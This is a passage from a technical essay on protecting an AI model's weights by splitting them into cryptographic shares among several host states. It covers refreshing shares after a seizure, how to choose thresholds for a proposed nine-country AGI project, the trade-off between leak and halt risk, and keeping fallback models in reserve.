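| Build a share for a replacement host | 24 terabytes received | 5.3 hours | 32 minutes |
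| Batched resharing by Yurek and colleagues | 2.9 petabytes received | 27 days | 2.7 days |

A seed is a short random number from which a program can generate as many random-looking numbers as it needs. If the four remaining hosts agree on a 32-byte seed, each can generate the same trillion curves and add the right heights to its own share, so only the seed crosses the network. In the three-server example, B and C can generate r in the same way. The hosts still have to rewrite their disks, which takes about 27 minutes for eight terabytes at five gigabytes a second.

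The seed method is easier to undo. If one host keeps the seed, a state that obtains it can calculate how every share changed and update the stolen one to match. If each host draws its own curves instead, the state would need records from two hosts (t hosts in general). A state might also get the seed by recording the encrypted message that carried it and later seizing a machine that holds the decryption key. The hosts should therefore encrypt the seed with a temporary key and erase the key afterwards.

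Checking every weight separately for sabotage would add far more data than the shares themselves contain. Checking random combinations of many weights at once takes less data, and a false number is very unlikely to cancel out in such a combination. Maram and colleagues use a test of this kind on the parts of a single secret.

After a seizure, the remaining hosts should refresh their shares before they look for a replacement host. The refresh makes the stolen share useless within about half an hour, and the large transfer to a new host can follow once it is safe. The new host gets a share on the new curve, which the state has never seen. Herzberg and colleagues use a similar method to rebuild the share of a server that has lost its own. Hosts that missed a refresh during a cable break could rejoin this way, provided that k hosts with current shares are still running.

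### When a refresh is too late or does not help

A refresh cannot undo a leak. If an alliance seizes three servers on the same morning and k is 3, it has the weights. If it takes one at nine o'clock and two more at noon, the hosts could finish a refresh from a common seed in time, but a refresh that needs 5.3 hours of transfers would still be running. Hosts also need to notice the first seizure. A silent server may only have lost its connection, and waiting to find out gives the alliance more time. Since a refresh from a seed takes little time, the safest rule is to refresh whenever a server disappears without explanation.

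Even if every refresh succeeds, repeated seizures can make the weights unrecoverable. With five hosts and k = 3, three seizures leave two hosts, which are too few to recover the weights. The state cannot recover them either, because its three shares come from different versions. The hosts need to replace lost hosts between seizures, or the developer needs a backup.

If officials copy a share in secret, the other hosts won't know to respond, so the hosts also need to refresh their shares on a schedule. The bandwidth is manageable even without seeds. If all five hosts draw their own curves once a week, each sends 32 terabytes, which averages about 0.4 gigabits a second. But a scheduled refresh does not help if officials have permanent access to a host, because they can copy every new share. The developer then has to count that host as compromised in every period.

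A government may also order a host to preserve its data, so an old share survives after the other hosts have erased theirs. The weights stay safe as long as nobody can collect k shares of the same version. A developer should therefore keep count of how many shares of each version someone could collect, including stolen copies, preserved files and forgotten backups.

Under additive sharing with no spare copy, the other hosts cannot recover the weights without the seized share, so refreshing their remaining shares would not help. The state can't read the model either, but it can stop anyone from running it again by withholding its share. The other hosts can keep their shares in the hope that the state returns the missing one, or delete them so that the state can never collect the full set.

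### Erasing a share when someone tampers with the server

A server can protect its share by making it unreadable as soon as someone opens the case. Overwriting eight terabytes would take too long, so the server keeps the disk encrypted and erases only the key, which takes a fraction of a second. Banks protect their keys this way, using tamper-resistant devices. If the model is running, the device also has to wipe the server's memory or cut the power.

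Erasing a share when an alarm goes off protects secrecy but makes the model less available. If all the servers are necessary for inference, a single erasure halts the model. With five hosts and k = 3, the weights are lost if three shares are erased before the hosts can rebuild any of them, unless somebody has a backup. A hostile state could cause this by setting off the alarms in three countries. An earthquake or a careless technician could also set one off.

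Hardware that erases its key when someone tampers with it does not stop an operator who obeys an order to copy the share, because the operator can log in without opening the machine. A host that erases a key after receiving an order to preserve data may be committing a crime, and its government may order it to turn off the tamper detection.

The hosts can reduce the legal risk by splitting the disk key among themselves. A server that restarts then needs the other hosts' help to unlock its disk. If a state seizes a server and the server loses power, the other hosts refuse to help and delete their pieces of the key. The local host has preserved its data as ordered, but nobody can read the disk. A court might still treat this as planned evasion, though most of the people responsible would be abroad. The arrangement doesn't help if the state takes over the server while it is running.

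Protocols designed for keys are fast enough for this purpose. In *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Reconfiguration and Its Applications*, Feng, Gao and colleagues tested a protocol that lets one group of servers help another create a new shared key. It took about a minute with 256 servers in 16 cities. The hosts could use the same approach for spare copies of the model by encrypting the complete weights, storing the encrypted file in several countries and splitting only the key. A refresh would then involve a few bytes instead of terabytes. This works only for storage, because the servers cannot run the model on the encrypted file.

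### Splitting the model by layers instead

Another approach gives each host some of the model's actual layers. A prompt passes through the hosts in order, and each processes it with unencrypted calculations. This is far faster than secret-shared inference. Petals, a system that splits a model this way without protecting its weights, has reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, whereas SIGMA would need about two minutes for one token.

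A thief could collect the layers one host at a time. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by changing the layers every 30 seconds. Suppose one host multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 15. The first host picks a random number, say 2, and doubles its 3 to get 6. The second halves its 5 to get 2.5. Together they still multiply by 15, but a thief who took the 3 before the change and the 2.5 after it would multiply by 7.5. The real system does this with large tables of numbers and their inverses, and both hosts discard each table after using it.

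The hosts send each other only these tables, not the weights. For a model with about a billion weights, one table is about 17 megabytes, while the model at the same precision is about four gigabytes. Long and colleagues report that the changes add 3% to the response time and 0.1% to the traffic. The model's answers stayed practically the same after 10,000 changes. When they combined layers from different times, the resulting model performed about as badly as an untrained one.

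A seizing state nevertheless gets much more than it would from a secret share, because it holds actual layers of the model and can see the intermediate results that pass through the host. If it collects all the layers at different times, it can repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues found that this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. They consider that beyond the means of even a medium-sized group of attackers, but a government with its own AI programme might find it worthwhile to save up to 40%.

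A state can also repair the model with little effort if it learns how the pieces changed. It can learn this from the tables if a host kept them, so this protection, like a refresh, depends on hosts erasing them. Someone who has the layers from before and after a single change can also work it out, which is why Long and colleagues make new participants wait a minute before joining. A state could also compare the intermediate results when the same prompt passes through at two different times. Long and colleagues consider this impractical to arrange and easy to block, but a government that is also a customer could at least send the same prompt twice.

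The method assumes a large pool of mostly honest participants, in which any attacker controls only a small fraction. A group of five host states is very different because each controls a fifth of the model. Long and colleagues tested the method only in simulations on a single machine. Without an extra copy of a layer, losing its host halts the model, but each copy gives a state another place to take that layer from.

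## Choosing the threshold: a nine-country proposal worked through

A developer can refresh and rebuild shares after a seizure, but it has to choose the number of hosts and the thresholds before anything goes wrong. Forethought, a research organisation, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* as work in progress in January 2026. The note is a useful test case because it contains a concrete proposal for dividing a model's weights among states. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

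### The proposal

Nine democracies would found the project. Five are the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the author considers essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more AI companies to build its own.

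The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and allow decryption only if two thirds of the founders agreed.

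The author mainly worries that one country could end up controlling superintelligence and become a dictator over the rest. The divided weights and the kill switches are meant to stop the United States from defecting, for example by taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. The author thinks a coalition is safer than a single democracy because each member will fear domination by the others and demand checks. The generous terms for the United States are meant to win its consent. They follow the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a global satellite communications system in the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat in detail.

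Dividing the weights also answers the objection that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading, which alone might make it undesirable. A reader raised this in the online comments on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The reply suggested giving the founders encrypted chunks of the weights, rather than all the technical information as Intelsat had done with satellites.

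The author has doubts about the proposal and would divide the weights only "if technically feasible". In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author concedes that the United States might plausibly refuse the kill switches. Under a milder variant, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only that share. The author has become more hesitant about the whole project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe. The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out both the kill switches and the divided weights.

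### What six of nine founders would control

Two thirds of nine is six, so k is 6 and the privacy threshold t is 5. Five captured shares would reveal nothing about the weights, and four founders could block decryption by refusing.

A threshold of k = 6 suits this group well. If the Five Eyes pooled their shares, they would still need one from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those four could together block decryption by withholding their shares. With k = 5, the Five Eyes could recover the weights on their own.

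The threshold doesn't match the voting rules, however. The United States has 52% of the votes, so no decision that requires two thirds can pass without it. But it holds only one of nine equal shares, so six other founders could decrypt the weights against its wishes, which American negotiators would probably notice.

The author suggests Shamir's method or something similar, which would be easiest to apply to the short key that decrypts the weights. The project could instead cut the weights themselves into nine sections, but that would be much weaker. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training it takes to restore a model when some of its weights are missing. The difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and location. Founders or a thief with six of the nine sections might therefore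 be able to train replacements for the rest.

Even with a properly divided key, the threshold controls only whether the weights can be unlocked. Once six founders have agreed, an ordinary data centre holds the readable weights in memory, and half of the computing power is in the United States. A US government that seized a running data centre would not need any founder's share of the key. The founders' remaining protection would be the kill switches, which American officials could try to disable.

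The project could close this gap by never assembling the weights, but that would require secret-shared inference, which is enormously slower. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can prove which program it is running. Reuel and colleagues suggest that several parties could share control of a model this way, but they describe the idea as hypothetical. The founders could release the key only to chips that proved they were running an agreed program, and require the chips to request it from six founders again after every restart. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that a government holding the chip could not break it open.

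### Running the model on nine shares

Suppose the nine founders chose secret-shared inference and kept k = 6, so t = 5. They could not use protocols that assume an honest majority, because five is more than half of nine. Classical Shamir multiplication, for example, would take 2t + 1 = 11 servers. The founders would need prepared triples from a dealer, or slower cryptography to make the triples themselves. With a stock of triples, any six could run the model, so m would be 6.

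Four founders could still halt it, and no protocol can prevent that without lowering t. They could do worse by sending false shares. With all nine online, the others can correct one false share and detect up to three, but four conspirators can choose theirs so that all nine shares fit the same wrong curve. The protocol would need extra authentication to expose them, and the five honest founders would still be too few to continue.

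Lowering k to 5 would restore the honest majority, since t would be 4, but it would also let the Five Eyes recover the weights by themselves. The founders would have to choose between a protocol that can guarantee an answer and a threshold that protects them from the largest alliance in the group.

The kill switches could undo most of the reliability gained by setting m at 6. If any one founder can switch off every data centre, the model runs only while all nine choose not to. Suppose each has a 5% chance of using its switch in a crisis, for good or bad reasons. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Requiring three founders to act together would cut this to 0.8%, and the eight other founders could still stop a defecting United States. Under the milder variant, a founder that destroyed its own chips would reduce the project's capacity, but an ordinary copy of the model could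 keep running elsewhere.

### The chances of a leak and a halt

To compare thresholds, suppose each host has the same chance s of capture, meaning that a particular adversary obtains its share, and the same chance o of absence. Suppose too that what happens to one host tells us nothing about the others. A leak then takes at least k captures, and a halt takes more than n − m absences:

leak = the sum of C(n, i) × sⁱ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n

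halt = the sum of C(n, j) × oʲ × (1 − o)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from n − m + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hosts from n. For example, with three hosts, k = 2 and s = 2%, exactly two captures can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98. That gives 0.1176%, and the chance of three captures adds 0.0008%. Engineers use similar sums for storage. *Optimal Information-Dispersal for Increasing the Reliability of a Distributed Service* (Sun and Shieh, 1997) studies files broken into n pieces, any m of which can rebuild the file.

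Nobody has a record of seized weight shares from which to estimate s and o, so the table uses illustrative values of s = 2% and o = 5% for a single crisis.

| Arrangement | k | m | Leak | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 3 | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3, prepared triples | 2 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5, prepared triples | 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5, classical multiplication | 3 | 5 | 0.008% | 22.6% |
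| 4-of-5, prepared triples | 4 | 4 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 6-of-9, prepared triples | 6 | 6 | 0.0000005% | 0.06% |

The two 3-of-5 arrangements differ only in m, yet one halts almost 200 times as often as the other, so a developer can't judge the risk of a halt from k alone. PUMA's arrangement, where k is 2 and m is 3, has the worse figure from each of the first two rows, a 0.12% chance of a leak and a 14.3% chance of a halt. The chance of a halt is lower if the surviving pair can restart.

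The 3-of-5 arrangement with triples beats 2-of-3 on both counts, as does 4-of-5 over 3-of-3. The very small figures deserve little trust, though. If s were 4% instead of 2%, the 3-of-5 leak risk would be nearly eight times as high, and the 6-of-9 risk about 60 times as high.

### How bad a leak is compared with a halt

The choice between 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with a halt. Moving to 4-of-5 lowers the chance of a leak by about 0.0077 percentage points and raises the chance of a halt by about 2.14 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a leak would be at least about 280 times as harmful as a halt. That might be true of a model that could help an enemy break into hospitals and power grids, but it surely isn't true of a translation service.

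Even experts can misjudge this balance. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, ran an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read votes. One trustee lost his part, and nobody could decrypt the result. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), the association reran the election with a 2-of-3 key, which made it possible for two trustees to collude.

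Owners of bitcoin face the same choice when they divide control of their money among several keys. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the threshold that minimises the owner's expected loss. If the owner has too few keys, they lose the whole value V. If the owner and a thief both have enough, each has an even chance of taking the money first. If p is the probability that the owner has enough keys and q is the probability that the thief does, the expected loss is Vpq/2 + V(1 − p).

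The owner's chance of getting enough keys, p, and the thief's chance, q, both fall as the threshold τ, the required fraction of the keys, goes up. Ray and Saraswathi assume that p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, so a and b measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the thief. The best threshold is the square root of (b − a)/ab. In their example, a is 1 and b is 2.5, which gives 0.77, or about seven keys out of nine. They find that better security justifies a higher threshold, because in their model it makes each additional required key a bigger obstacle to the thief while the owner's risk of a lockout stays the same.

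Two of their assumptions fit weight shares badly. They assume that losing too many keys is permanent, as it is for a bitcoin owner, but a halted model can run again when the hosts return. They also treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because both require two thirds of the keys. With the illustrative figures above, 4-of-6 has a leak risk of 0.0002% and a halt risk of 0.22%, both far below those of 2-of-3. The safety of a rule like "two thirds of the founders" therefore depends heavily on how many founders there are.

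### When hosts act together

All these figures assume that hosts act independently, which states are unlikely to do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that three allied hosts in a 3-of-5 group pool their shares. The leak risk becomes 1% plus 99% of the original 0.0078%, or about 1.008%, which is 130 times the original risk. Nearly all of it comes from the alliance, so making each server harder to break into would barely reduce it.

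If the threshold were raised by one, to 4-of-5, the three allies would need one more share from the other two hosts, and would have about a 4% chance of capturing one. The leak risk would fall to 0.04%. A developer should therefore set k above the size of the largest alliance it can imagine, and leave room for at least one theft.

Five of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal are the Five Eyes allies. If there is a 1% chance that these five pool their shares, and then about a 7.8% chance that they also capture a share from one of the other four, the leak risk under 6-of-9 is about 0.08%. That is about 150,000 times the figure in the table, but still far below the 1% risk under k = 5.

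Hosts can also drop out in groups. Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, call tolerating such failures a key issue for keeping widely distributed storage available. The Gulf war showed how one conflict can take out servers in two countries. A 1% chance that three of five hosts drop out together raises a 3-of-5 scheme's risk of halting from 0.12% to 1.1%. American sanctions could easily cut off more hosts at once than would join together to steal the weights.

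### Why a seizure counts twice

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) distinguishes keys that are safe, lost, leaked or stolen. Nobody can use a lost key, both the owner and the thief can use a leaked one, and only the thief can use a stolen one. Similarly, a share of the weights is lost if its server is destroyed, leaked if someone secretly copies it, and stolen if the server is seized. A stolen share brings the thief closer to reconstructing the weights and also leaves the hosts one server closer to being unable to run the model.

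The table applies this to five hosts with k = 3 and m = 3, at the same illustrative rates. The percentages are the chances that further events will cause a leak or a halt.

| What has happened | Further captures that cause a leak | Further absences that cause a halt | Leak | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| One server is offline | 3 | 2 | 0.008% | 1.4% |
| A state has secretly copied one share | 2 | 3 | 0.23% | 0.12% |
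| A state has seized one server | 2 | 2 | 0.23% | 1.4% |
| After that seizure, the other four have refreshed | 3 | 2 | 0.003% | 1.4% |

After a seizure, a refresh restores the margin against leaks within minutes if the hosts use a common seed. Restoring the margin against halts requires a replacement host, and the group remains about 12 times as likely to halt as before the seizure until that host has received its share.

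### Adding servers

Adding hosts can reduce both the leak risk and the halt risk. With nine hosts, k = 5 and m = 5, the leak risk is 0.00004% and the halt risk is 0.003%, both much lower than with 3-of-5. But if every multiplication needs all the hosts, going from five to nine raises the halt risk from 22.6% to 37%.

Adding one server may not make the model safer. Eyal found that when theft is the only danger, adding a key to an odd number of keys does not make a wallet more secure. Under 2-of-3, two seizures cause a failure. With a fourth host, two seizures leak the weights if k = 2 and halt the model if k = 3. Because there are now more pairs of servers to seize, the risk of a failure roughly doubles, from 0.12% to 0.23%. A fifth host lowers it to 0.008%, because a failure then requires three seizures.

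The hard part is finding hosts that are really independent. Every host also adds traffic, another set of laws and another operator who could make a mistake.

### Requiring a share from each bloc

The founders could require consent from both groups of states instead of raising the threshold. They would first split each weight into two additive pieces, which for a weight of 7 might again be 58 and 50. The Five Eyes would divide the 58 among themselves with a 3-of-5 scheme. The other four would divide the 50 with a 2-of-4 scheme, for instance by each holding one value of the line 50 + 10x at x = 1 to 4, which gives 60, 70, 80 and 90. Any two of them can recover the 50, but it is a random number without the 58.

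Five shares can now be enough to recover the weights, but only if three come from one group and two from the other. If the Five Eyes pooled all their shares, they would still need two more. The servers can run the model on these shares because recovering a number takes only adding and scaling, and Beaver triples work with any such scheme. The drawback is that three refusals within one group halt the model, whereas an ordinary 6-of-9 scheme takes four.

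Intelsat had a similar rule for votes. The United States started with 60.1% of them, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European support. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

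### Giving some states more shares

A state that pays for most of a project may expect more than one share in nine. The simplest way to give the United States more weight is to give it several shares. Suppose it holds three, each other founder holds one, and k is 7. The United States then needs four partners to recover the weights, while the other eight founders can recover them without it only if at least seven agree. The American server must store three times as much data, and anyone who seizes it gets three shares at once.

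A state can also get a full veto. The founders would split each weight into two additive pieces, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the remaining eight countries so that any five of them can recover it. This would match the proposed voting rules much better than nine equal shares would.

The table compares these rules at the same illustrative rates. The leak column includes a 1% chance that the Five Eyes pool their shares, and the halt column assumes prepared triples and no kill switches.

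| Who can recover the weights | Leak | Halt | Smallest group that can halt the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six founders | 0.08% | 0.06% | Any four |
| Three of the Five Eyes and two of the other four | 0.002% | 0.16% | Three from the same bloc |
| The US and four others, or at least seven without the US | 1% | 0.29% | The US and any two others |
| The US and any five others | 0.08% | 5% | The US alone |

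Extra American shares are a poor compromise because the Five Eyes would together hold seven, enough to recover the weights alone. Raising k to 8 would fix this, but the model would then stop if the United States and any one other founder left. An American veto does not make a leak noticeably less likely, and it makes a halt about 80 times as likely, since the model stops whenever the American server does. The bloc rule gives the best protection against the Five Eyes and only modestly increases halts. It would do less against an alliance that included states from both groups.

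### Separate thresholds for running and releasing

The founders might want to let any three states run the model but require six before anyone can get the weights. Secret sharing alone cannot do this, because the number of states needed to run the model (m) is never smaller than the number needed to obtain the weights (k). Hardware can enforce both thresholds, as the internet's domain name system shows. A master key signs the records at the top of that system so that computers can detect forgeries. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), any three of seven officers can activate the key, but recovering the key that protects its backups takes five of seven other people. Engadget's *Seven physical keys serve as the internet's horcrux* reports that this second group is spread around the world.

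This works because the master key sits in a tamper-resistant device that signs records without revealing it. Three officers can make the device sign but cannot take the key away. Protecting a model this way would require tamper-resistant chips big enough to run it, and the government of the country where the chips are could spend years trying to break them. The officers also have an easier job than a model's hosts, because they can prepare signatures in advance, while hosts cannot answer prompts before they arrive. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, but the officers can prepare signatures that expire up to 180 days ahead.

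IANA requires every holder of a recovery share to prove once a year that they still have it, a practice worth copying in any case. Such a check would reveal a lost share while enough others remained to rebuild it.

Thresholds can also change over time. Ray and Saraswathi find that if owners gradually lose keys, the threshold should usually start high and fall later. If a thief's chances grow much faster than the owner's shrink, it should rise instead. The Bitcoin network can enforce such a schedule automatically, but hosts of weight shares have to reshare the weights to lower k, which they can do only while they still have enough shares to meet the old threshold. Regular refreshes weaken the case for a rising threshold, because a thief has to start again each time.

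### Keeping an ordinary model in reserve

A fallback model reduces the harm from a halt, though not the chance of one. Each host country could keep a weaker model on ordinary machines at home and switch to it when the shared model stops. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier developers hedge by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, negotiating guarantees of access, and pooling capability within a region.

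The substitute's usefulness would depend on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American tests from July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A defender who fell back on such a model would still have useful help, though less than an attacker with a better one. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that open-weight models are more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

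A good fallback justifies a higher threshold for the shared model. Without one, 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 only if a leak does at least about 280 times as much harm as a halt. If the fallback provides nine tenths of the shared model's value during an outage, a halt does a tenth as much harm, so a leak needs to be only about 28 times as harmful as a halt without the fallback. The fallback needs its own chips and staff, and it should not depend on suppliers whose withdrawal could halt the shared model.

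### Matching the threshold to the purpose

A developer whose model would be dangerous in hostile hands should set k above the number of hosts in the largest likely alliance, accept that the service will sometimes stop, and pay for a fallback. Continuity matters more for a service that hospitals or emergency services rely on, so five independent hosts with k = 3 and a large stock of triples would suit it better, provided no three are close allies. If the developer can find only three independent hosts, 2-of-3 is a reasonable choice for a model whose theft would be expensive but not catastrophic.

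States that mainly want to stop one another from taking control should prefer the bloc rule and require several founders to act together to trigger a kill switch. If the United States will not join without a veto, they will have to accept frequent halts, which again makes a fallback valuable.

They should also expect the veto to last. The United States agreed in Intelsat's interim terms to renegotiate later, and the new agreements capped its votes at 40% in 1973. The founders of an AI project could write the same promise into a treaty, but the other eight countries could not move the weights to a new sharing scheme without the American piece. Even if the United States took part, they could not check that it had erased its old piece.
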